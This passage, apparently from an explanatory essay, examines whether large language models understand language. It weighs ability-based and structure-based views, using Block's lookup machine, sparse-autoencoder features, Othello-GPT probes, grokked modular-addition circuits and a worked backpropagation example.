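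Later models have come much closer to meeting his conditions. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, citing a 2025 study by Jones and colleagues. They add that the leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. For the ability view, mathematics is probably the most telling of these, because a fluent guess at a hard problem is nearly always wrong and examiners can check the answer. If the examiners also wrote the problem and never published it, the model can't have copied the solution.

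### Taking the conversation at face value

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from a few ordinary observations and conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They observe, for example, that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. They then link one mental capacity to another. On their view, anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and it believes whatever it knows. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions come from intentions, and that intentions involve goals.

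Someone could resist this view by accepting that a chatbot answered a question about the capital of Spain but denying that it knows what the capital is. Cappelen and Dever reply that we infer knowledge from right answers all the time, for instance whenever we set an exam. Anyone who refuses to make this inference for chatbots needs a reason for treating them differently, and also has to explain why the chatbot keeps getting the answers right.

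Cappelen and Dever's view is not, strictly speaking, a version of the ability view, because they treat conversation as strong evidence of understanding but deny that understanding consists in it. They therefore need to explain why the evidence is strong, and they appeal to how well people detect minds. People almost never think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbour has none, and Cappelen and Dever put our accuracy at well over 99 per cent. They discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules. A company vice-president who typed to it without knowing what it was lost patience after four of its sentences.

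This record is limited because it comes from a world in which nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was human. A test for fluent conversation alone would have sorted neighbours from refrigerators just as well, but it would give us no information about a fluent machine. Cappelen and Dever anticipate a similar objection and point out that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours. But that shows only how readily we attribute minds, not how accurately, because we can't be wrong about a robot in a novel if the novelist has decided that it thinks. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) shares some of their outlook but also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions. And while nobody disagrees about refrigerators, people who have thought hard about language models still disagree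 about them.

### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test but, he argued, would have no intelligence at all. The conversation is limited to five minutes. A person could type only a finite number of sensible things first, and the programmers store one sensible reply to each. They do the same for the finite number of things the person could type after each of those exchanges, and so on until the five minutes are full. When the machine is running, it looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply, without working anything out.

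Nobody could build the table. Suppose the person types 100 words in five minutes, and that at each point only ten words would make sense. The person could then type 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of words, and the table would need replies to all of them. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²⁰ conversations.

Block's machine matters even though nobody could ever build it, because the ability view is a claim about what understanding consists in. If understanding were just the ability to converse sensibly, anything with that ability would understand, including the machine. Most people who think about it conclude that it understands nothing, and if they are right, the ability to converse is not enough. Block inferred that some kinds of internal structure don't produce intelligence, however good the conversation, but he did not infer that only one kind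 can.

A defender of the ability view can accept that the machine understands, but few people find that believable. Or the defender can point out that the machine has no replies for the sixth minute, whereas real understanding has no such limit. But we can just as well imagine a table that covers an eighty-year conversation, which is longer than any human being talks. A better answer is to put a condition on how the system produces its replies. Gubelmann has in effect done so already, because his pupil counts as a reader only if she has not learned the texts by heart. Whether she has is partly a fact about how she produces the words, so his account is not purely about behaviour. This makes little practical difference, because giving the pupil new texts is a good way to find out whether she has been memorising.

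Block's example is less of a problem for Cappelen and Dever. They argue that the mere possibility of a mindless talker doesn't weaken our evidence about chatbots. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be found in the same position. They allow that a sceptic could make a stronger case by identifying what the imaginary machine lacks and then showing that language models lack it too. Block's machine retrieves every reply whole, which suggests a candidate, so it matters whether language models do the same.

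### What a model can store

Language models don't generally answer by looking up stored responses, as Block's imagined machine does. Millière and Buckner say that the models are not literally machines of this kind, and they cite three studies from 2025. Prashanth and colleagues found that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word. Padmakumar and colleagues found that models also produce output that appears nowhere in that text. According to Morris and colleagues, there is a limit to how much a model can memorise.

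A model's size bounds how much text it can store. A model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 14 gigabytes. A trillion words of English take up about 6,000 gigabytes, and even compressed to an eighth of that, the text would be more than 50 times the size of the model. The model can't contain all of that text word for word, let alone Block's table. To predict the text well, it has to rely on regularities that hold across many passages.

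Output counts in favour of understanding only if it is right as well as new, however, since a monkey at a typewriter also produces strings that nobody has written before. Even then, a sceptic may ask how new the output is. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who grants that models do more than retrieve but holds that they succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples. This sceptic can cite tasks on which performance collapses after a superficial change of wording, and experiments in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it.

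### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. A skilled pianist may play badly when tired, and someone who can't read music may play one piece well after learning it by watching a friend's hands. The distinction is essential to the ability view because that view identifies understanding with competence, and a test shows only performance.

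A program can score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang revised a test in which a program has to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. They suspected that programs were choosing whichever sentence shared the most words with the question, so they added about 50,000 questions that seemed to have an answer in the passage but had none. According to Gubelmann, the score of a strong program fell from 86 per cent on the old version to 66 on the new one. Shortly afterwards BERT scored 83 on the new version, although it was the same model that was so little affected by the word "not". It is hard to design a test that rules out every shortcut in advance.

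A high score may also reflect recall if the benchmark, or something close to it, was in the training text. Chen and colleagues mention a related problem, Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. When developers tune their models to do well on a well-known benchmark, the score becomes weaker evidence of the ability it was supposed to measure.

Competence can also exceed performance. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that a model did better on reasoning problems when the prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The weights were the same with and without the instruction, so the model could do more than its lower score suggested. We don't usually say that a pupil lacks an ability because her teacher had to remind her to show her working, which is a reason to credit the ability to the model alone rather than to the model together with the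 prompt.

Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories might be just as unimpressed by people who can't say what happened 742 days ago. This is a good reply to anyone who takes a silly mistake as proof that the system understands nothing, but it is weaker when the question is whether a model understands one particular thing, such as negation. In that case, systematic mistakes about negation are the evidence we should look at, unless something else explains them.

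Even with a fair test, we have to decide which ability the score is evidence of. A model that correctly answers 1,000 questions about English contract law may understand contract law, or only the parts that examiners often ask about. Millière and Buckner recommend borrowing from cognitive science, where experimenters state which ability they are testing, use new materials and control for cues that might give away the answer.

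### Convenient words taken literally

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that language models are so convincing that people begin to take shorthand descriptions of them literally. He includes "understanding" among the words that can mislead people in this way. He doesn't object to the shorthand itself, as when someone says that their watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. This is harmless because nobody takes it literally. The speaker is adopting what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it were a rational agent in order to make sense of what it does.

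Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. She might naturally say that both of them knew. But Bob could look at a map, ask someone else or change his mind, and he answered because he wanted to tell Alice something. The bare language model behind the chatbot computed which words were likely to come next. Shanahan thinks that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone who knows that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't thereby know any further fact.

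If Shanahan's argument stopped there, it would be close to the redescription fallacy, since a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton and is also worth a hundred dollars. But his main complaint is that the model can't check its words against the world or revise them based on what it finds. These are missing abilities, so a defender of the ability view can take the complaint seriously without accepting anything Searle says, and developers can do something about it. Shanahan grants that talk of belief is more compelling when a larger system consults outside sources, and he doesn't rule out that some system based on a language model could deserve such words. Many chatbots now search the web and run code, so his argument is weaker against them than against the simple question-answering system he described.

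Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that we speak loosely when we say ChatGPT understands a question. People who speak loosely usually back down when pressed. If you say it's three o'clock and a friend points out that it's two minutes past, you agree at once. The owner of the watch would back down just as quickly. Many chatbot users would not, although Shanahan expects that a wise engineer might. We can therefore learn what people meant from how readily they back down, but not which of them is right.

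Shanahan also relies on Wittgenstein but draws nearly the opposite lesson from Gubelmann's. For Wittgenstein, using language is part of what people do together. A child learns to speak among people with whom it shares a world. Shanahan thinks mutual understanding and trust depend on this shared "form of life", and that we have no such thing in common with a language model. Gubelmann admits in a footnote that most Wittgenstein scholars may reject his account, because they think understanding a language involves norms that in practice apply only to human beings.

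His usual answer to critics, that understanding requires no mysterious extra ingredient, works well against anyone who demands a hidden inner experience. It works less well here, because a form of life is not hidden. When someone apologises for giving you the wrong date, you expect them to get it right the next time, and you can hold it against them if they don't. A chatbot with fixed weights and no record of past conversations can apologise to one user for a wrong date and then give the same wrong date to the next. It has used the words of an apology appropriately within the conversation, but what normally follows an apology is missing. On Wittgenstein's own view of language, what follows may be part of understanding the word "sorry".

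## The view that understanding is a matter of internal structure

People who deny that Block's machine understands are judging it by how it produces its answers. Some philosophers judge every system this way, and Chen and colleagues call their view a model-based account. Unlike Searle, these philosophers can allow that a computer program has the right internal structure for understanding.

### Grasping connections

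Anyone who holds this view must say which internal structure counts as understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws its account from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm gives a similar account. Alison Hills connects understanding with the ability to handle new cases and to work out what would happen if things were different.

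Suppose a student has memorised three facts: the highest tides come at new moon, they also come at full moon, and both the sun and the moon pull on the sea. She understands the tides better once she sees that at new moon and full moon the sun and the moon pull along the same line, so their effects add up. She can then work out, without being told, that tides would be lower if the Earth had no moon.

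Seeing the connection also leaves her with less to remember. Daniel Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a kind of compression. In the falling-objects example, LOOK-UP would need 1,000 entries to cover every tenth of a second up to 100 seconds, while EQUATION would need only one line. Compression can't be enough by itself, because a zip file is compressed but understands nothing. The system must also be able to use the compressed form to work out answers.

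Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge and usually hold that knowledge requires belief. Chen and colleagues point out that such accounts are hard to apply to machines because it is controversial whether current AI systems believe anything. They suggest extending the accounts to internal representations that have the right content without being beliefs.

Beckmann and Queloz look for such representations using mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a network's weights and activations which computations produce its output. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which builds on the one before it.

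| Tier | What researchers have to find inside the network | Main example | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal pattern that unites many descriptions of the same thing | A pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet, a deployed chatbot model |
| State-of-the-world | Links between such patterns that match the facts, and that change when the facts change | A record of the board in the game of Othello | A small transformer trained only on Othello moves |
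| Principled | A compact circuit that computes the answers to a whole class of questions | Addition on a clock with 113 hours | A one-layer transformer trained only on such sums |

The Othello and addition networks are toy networks, which researchers train on one narrow task so that they can study them closely.

### Concepts as directions

Someone who has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise the bridge from its name, from a photograph or from the words "the orange bridge in San Francisco". Linking these also helps a language model predict the next token, because the same continuations are likely after all of them. The question is whether training produces a single internal pattern that links them.

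The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each unit. A feature is a direction in that space, and its strength is how far the arrow extends in that direction. To find the strength, we multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. Suppose a layer has three units and the direction for "bridge" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a text produces activations of (2, 5, 1), the strength of "bridge" is 1.2 + 4 + 0 = 5.2. If it produces (4, −3, 7), the strength is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, although the individual activations are large.

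Researchers call the idea that networks store concepts in this way the linear representation hypothesis. A layer with 1,000 units can represent more than 1,000 concepts. It has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units, and a network can use those too. Researchers call this superposition. Features stored this way interfere with one another slightly. If the directions for two features are 88 degrees apart, a strength of 10 on one produces a strength of about 0.35 on the other. This does little harm as long as few features are relevant to any one text. Superposition also means that a single unit contributes to many features, so we can't find a concept by examining units one at a time.

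To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations x of one layer and computes a strength fᵢ for each of a very large number of candidate features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activations as well as it can by adding up the candidates' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The letters e, d and b stand for the autoencoder's own weights. Its training lowers this quantity:

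|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ |dᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for every feature used, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes the autoencoder rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time. Otherwise it could simply copy them, because it has more units than the layer it is trained on. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what it stands for.

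*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then offering to the public. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million candidate features, of which about 12 million became active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. The features the method found may therefore leave up to 35 per cent of that variance unexplained.

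One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz treat the evidence about it as three tests. One is sensitivity, which is whether the feature becomes active whenever the bridge comes up. Anthropic reports that it became active for English mentions of the name and for discussions in Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

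To test whether the feature responds only to the bridge, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which it was active. Nearly all the strongest activations came from references to the bridge. Weaker ones also came from other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

The third test is causal. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," instead of its usual answer that it was an AI and had no physical form. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's responses drifted towards the bridge as researchers turned the feature up. So the feature affects the output in a way that fits its label. The test is less informative about ordinary use, because the feature never gets that high without intervention. To show that the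 model relies on the feature when someone asks about San Francisco, researchers would have to remove the feature and see whether the answer gets worse.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" label may give researchers false confidence, because it is based on the feature's strongest examples, and most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to ignore activations below about half the maximum. That would be reasonable if the model's later layers ignored them too, but if those layers respond to weak activations, the feature has a second role that the label leaves out.

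Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders produced interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that training gave the model a concept, which makes the causal test more important. Templeton and colleagues make a related point about features for lying and deception. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and a feature's existence doesn't show which of them applies.

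Having a concept also involves connecting it with others. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor, for example, must connect it to being unmarried. Beckmann and Queloz think transformers make such connections mainly in the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately, after attention has brought in information from other tokens. When a "cat" feature is active there, the weights can also activate features for "mammal" and "furry".

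### Facts, and a board the network never saw

Facts work in much the same way on this account, except that the connections depend on how the world happens to be. The weights might link the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to features for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937". Experiments that intervene on language models support the idea that the models recall facts about a subject this way. How they handle exceptions is less clear. For example, the bridge did not exist in 1900, so it was not in San Francisco then, and Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year might block the usual link. They know of no test of this idea.

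Facts that change during a conversation pose a harder problem, because the weights stay the same. Researchers have used the board game Othello to study how a transformer might keep track of such changes. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must enclose a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the enclosed discs to that colour. A list of moves doesn't directly give a disc's current colour, since later moves may have flipped it several times.

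In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between human players.

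On games that were not in the training data, the version trained on random games ranked an illegal move as most probable 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on human games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that opened with a disc on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

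They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations of one layer, here whether a square is empty, black or white. A linear probe can only add up the activations in fixed proportions. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can combine them in more complicated ways. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind of probe across all layers.

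| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The row for random weights matters because a powerful probe could in principle compute the state of the board by itself from whatever trace of the moves the activations contain. If that explained the results, the probes should have done about as well on the untrained network. They did far worse, so training must have put information about the board into the activations in a form that is much easier for a probe to extract.

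The linear probes failed because Li and colleagues had trained them to identify each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. To predict legal moves, a network needs to represent whose disc it is, not its colour. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so no single direction in the activations could stand for "black" throughout the game. Linear probes succeeded with the new labels, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives their accuracy as 90.8 per cent in the first layer and 99.5 per cent from the sixth layer on.

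### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

We might be able to detect something in a system even if the system itself does not represent it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model, which may have no variable for jet streams even though a meteorologist could detect them in the pattern of simulated winds. We would not say that the model understands jet streams. Similarly, we might be able to recover the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activations even if the network does not use that information to choose its predictions.

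A probe can also detect a different property from the one the researcher intended. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to tell true statements from false ones that did worse than chance on negated versions of the same statements. The probes had probably learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

Philosophers have therefore proposed stricter criteria. Millière and Buckner say that theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. The internal state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to guide its behavior. A probe tests only whether the information is there. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information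 about a noun's number (singular or plural) from a language model's activations, and the model became worse at choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are".

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on Othello-GPT. They chose one square, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps, without changing the weights, until the probe reported a black disc there. They did this in several successive layers because later layers would otherwise have drawn on the old board again. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* got similar control over the predictions simply by adding and subtracting vectors. Unlike the jet streams, then, the board that the probes found affects what the network does, and changing it has the effect that a change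 to the real board should have.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. To say that a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee instead of a fly, we need a standard for what its brain state is supposed to indicate. Without one, we could say that the state stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Many philosophers find that standard in the history that selected the state, which for a network would be its training. Given such a standard, researchers can test whether a wrong internal state causes a wrong answer. If a model writes "the key are", for example, a probe may show that its internal state encodes the noun as plural. If changing that state to singular makes the model write "the key is", the model probably misrepresented the noun.

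Beckmann and Queloz offer two further reasons for thinking that Othello-GPT represents the board. First, linear probes can read the board's state, though the network could easily have stored the same information in a form they couldn't read. Second, the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough grid like the board's. They are cautious about the grid because Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of it even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves, so it may partly come from the method, and because it remains to be shown how the network uses it.

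The success of linear probes is also good evidence, but researchers found the simple pattern only after trying a different description of the board, so Newman's objection about freely chosen relations still has some force. The interventions answer it better than the probes do, because a researcher can't choose which moves the network will predict after the change.

Later work suggests that the result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. In a test that linked the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, accuracy reached 99 per cent, and the models had learned very similar features. Several of these models are much larger than the original Othello-GPT, but the experiment still concerns a game with fixed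 rules and no hidden information.

The degree of understanding that a record of the board amounts to depends partly on how the network uses it. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. Distant squares also mattered in the version trained on human games, as one would expect if the predictions depended on the whole position. But Millière and Buckner find no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board to try out future moves. Someone who requires a world model to support planning would say that Othello-GPT has only a record of the present position. There is a separate dispute about whether that record is coherent.

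### Addition on a clock

A pupil could memorise every sum up to 20 and still not understand addition. To understand it, she would need to see that one procedure gives all the answers. Beckmann and Queloz use the term "principled understanding" for the grasp of a rule that unites many facts. Their main evidence for it comes from a network that at first only memorised sums.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which is like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

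The network soon got all the training sums right and almost all the others wrong, as we would expect of a lookup table. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein. Calling it that assumes the network came to understand the sums, which is what we want to find out, so it is better to look at how the network was getting the answers.

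An ordinary clock shows the method. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°. A full turn is 360°, so the hand ends up at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. This is the correct answer for 9 + 5 on a clock, reached without a separate step to subtract 12.

The network has no hand to turn, but it can get the same result by arithmetic. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give the position of a point on the circle. It then combines the two points using these identities, in which w converts a number into an angle:

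cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 9 and 5 on the ordinary clock, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c from 0 to 112 a score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

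The α's are fixed positive numbers. If c is the right answer, the angle in every term is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, its maximum. With k = 1 alone, a neighbouring answer would have a cosine of 0.998, almost as high. Larger values of k separate neighbours more, because each step covers an angle k times as large. If all five α's were 1, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2. Each term also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but these differ for each k, so the right answer has the highest total.

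Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for this account. The vectors for the numbers varied in waves of only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The cosine formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with the formula's output, the loss on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This improvement suggests that the remaining 5 per cent of the variance was mostly noise.

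They also removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all the frequencies outside those five improved it. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines for the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. These tests meet the use condition about as fully as one could ask, because they show that the network depends on the circuit and very little else.

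Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to find out when the circuit appeared. They measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, but its results on new sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only when the memorised answers faded, between passes 9,400 and 14,000. A test on new sums at pass 9,000 would have shown almost no ability to add, even though most of the circuit was already there.

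Training included weight decay, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. Without it or a similar penalty, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the circuit. Nanda and colleagues think the penalty favoured the circuit because the circuit could solve the task with smaller weights. This fits Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression, since one small procedure replaced thousands of separate answers.

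Beckmann and Queloz argue that the clock circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it relies on true geometric facts, unites many sums under one procedure and gets new sums right. Most of this is also true of a pocket calculator, which contains a compact circuit that adds correctly, but hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers designed the calculator's circuit whereas the network's emerged from examples, but then understanding would depend on a structure's history as well as the structure itself. Or they could accept that both have a little understanding of a very narrow subject, which seems more consistent with their view.

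The subject is narrow, as a Woodward-style what-if question shows. On a clock with 114 hours, 55 + 71 would be 12, and a child who understood the clock could work that out. The network can't be given this question as input, because the number of hours is fixed in its weights.

Researchers have since found related but not always identical circuits in other toy networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different circuits for the same sums under different training settings, and argues that they all implement a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a kind of network that generates images) when the numbers were given as pictures.

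Multiplication seemed to be an exception. Networks could learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their activations appeared to contain waves of every frequency, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the method of analysis, which suited addition but not multiplication. A suitable method reveals a simple pattern, in which the network turns multiplication into addition much as a table of logarithms does. Take multiplication modulo 7, where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. Every number from 1 to 6 is then a power of 3, so that 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 6 by 5, we add the exponents and get 3⁸. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁸ leaves the same remainder as 3², which is 2. Multiplying directly gives 30, which also leaves 2. As with the colours in Othello, researchers missed a simple structure because they had described the task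 in the wrong terms, so failing to find such a structure is weak evidence that it isn't there.

### Circuits in deployed models

Such circuits are much harder to find in a model that people use. Researchers can check their account of a toy network against all 12,769 inputs because the network does only one thing. A deployed model does many things with the same weights, and researchers usually have to study it one kind of prompt at a time.

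In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published methods that partly automate the search for circuits. Beckmann and Queloz report that these researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 models for recognising people and places, planning the lines of a poem, suggesting medical diagnoses and refusing unsafe requests. One circuit, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts where a line of text will break when every line has a maximum width. It represents the number of characters so far and the maximum width, and attention heads rotate one representation relative to the other to detect when the line is near its limit. So a deployed model also contains a circuit that calculates by rotation, as the toy network does with its clock. Several studies have found that language models also use waves of different frequencies for ordinary addition, along with rougher estimates.

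There is less evidence for records of the world in deployed models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes that could read the longitude and latitude of places from Llama-2's activations. The activations therefore contain this information, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses it to answer questions about distance or direction. Millière and Buckner (2026) still consider it controversial whether real language models use an internal structure that matches the structure of the world, as Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board.

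On the structural view, to show that a model understands contract law, researchers would have to find internal states for things such as offers, acceptances and breaches, with connections that match how these depend on one another in law. A high score or a feature for "contract" would not be nearly enough. Researchers would also have to show that changing one of those states changes the model's conclusions as it should. For instance, altering the state for whether an offer had lapsed before anyone accepted it should change the model's answers about whether there was a contract and whether anyone could be in breach of it.

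## The view that the training procedure does the learning, not the network alone

Nobody designed the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for adding numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. It formed while a program adjusted a network's weights thousands of times, and they had to analyze the trained network to find out how it worked. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges says of neural networks in general that gradient descent carved all the details into them and "no person did it". If so, we might credit the learning to gradient descent rather than to the network, which it shaped as a sculptor shapes marble.

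People sometimes shorten this view to "backpropagation does the learning." That names the wrong part of the training procedure, but the underlying claim is reasonable.

### A function and the program that changes it

We can write a network as a function:

y = f(x, w)

Here x is the input, w stands for all the weights, and y is the output. As Millière and Buckner explain, the architecture (how the layers connect) and the values of the weights together fix which output goes with each input. Nothing in f gives w a new value. If we run f a trillion times, the weights at the end are the same as at the start. Training therefore needs a second function:

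new w = U(w, data)

The training procedure U takes the current weights and some data and returns new weights. It is a separate program from the network, and developers can delete it after training without changing the model's answers.

The claim, then, is that a network improves in training only because U replaces its weights, and that U is not part of the network. If "the network" means f, this is plainly true. The dispute is about whether f alone is what we mean when we say that a network learned French. (Whether a network can learn from a prompt is a separate question.)

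Ordinary code defines the network separately from the procedure that trains it. *The Path to AI*, a set of lecture slides by Fleuret, includes a short program for training an image classifier. One block defines the model. A loop below it runs the model on an input, computes the loss, clears the derivatives left over from the previous iteration, and then uses two separate commands to compute new derivatives and change the weights.

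### One training step

The smallest network that shows what each part does has one input and two weights in a row:

y = w₂ · w₁ · x

Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 0.4. A training step goes as follows.

The training example consists of an input, x = 2, and a target, 1. Someone usually has to label a photograph before a network can train on it, but a text contains its own targets, because each token is the target for the tokens before it. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, regards this feature of text as the step that made language modelling possible, and thinks popular accounts give too much credit to faster hardware and more data.

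**Forward pass.** The first weight gives h = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second gives y = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

**Loss.** The output should have been 1. This example uses half the squared error, ½(y − 1)², which makes the arithmetic easier than the logarithm that language models use. The loss is ½ × 0.36 = 0.18.

**Backpropagation.** The algorithm starts from the loss and works backwards. If y rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of y − 1 = −0.6. Multiplying by what lies between y and each weight gives the two derivatives:

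∂L/∂w₂ = (y − 1) · h = −0.6 × 1 = −0.60

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 1) · w₂ · x = −0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = −0.48

The second line means that raising w₁ by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0048.

The optimiser, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of each derivative from its weight. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.048 = 0.548 and w₂ becomes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. If we run the network again on the same input, the output is 0.504 and the loss is 0.123.

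We could have found the derivatives without backpropagation by changing one weight at a time and running the network again to see how the loss changed. That is easy with two weights, but a model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion extra forward passes for every step. Backpropagation computes the −0.6 once and reuses it for every weight further back, so it gets all the derivatives in a single backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

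### What is wrong with the slogan

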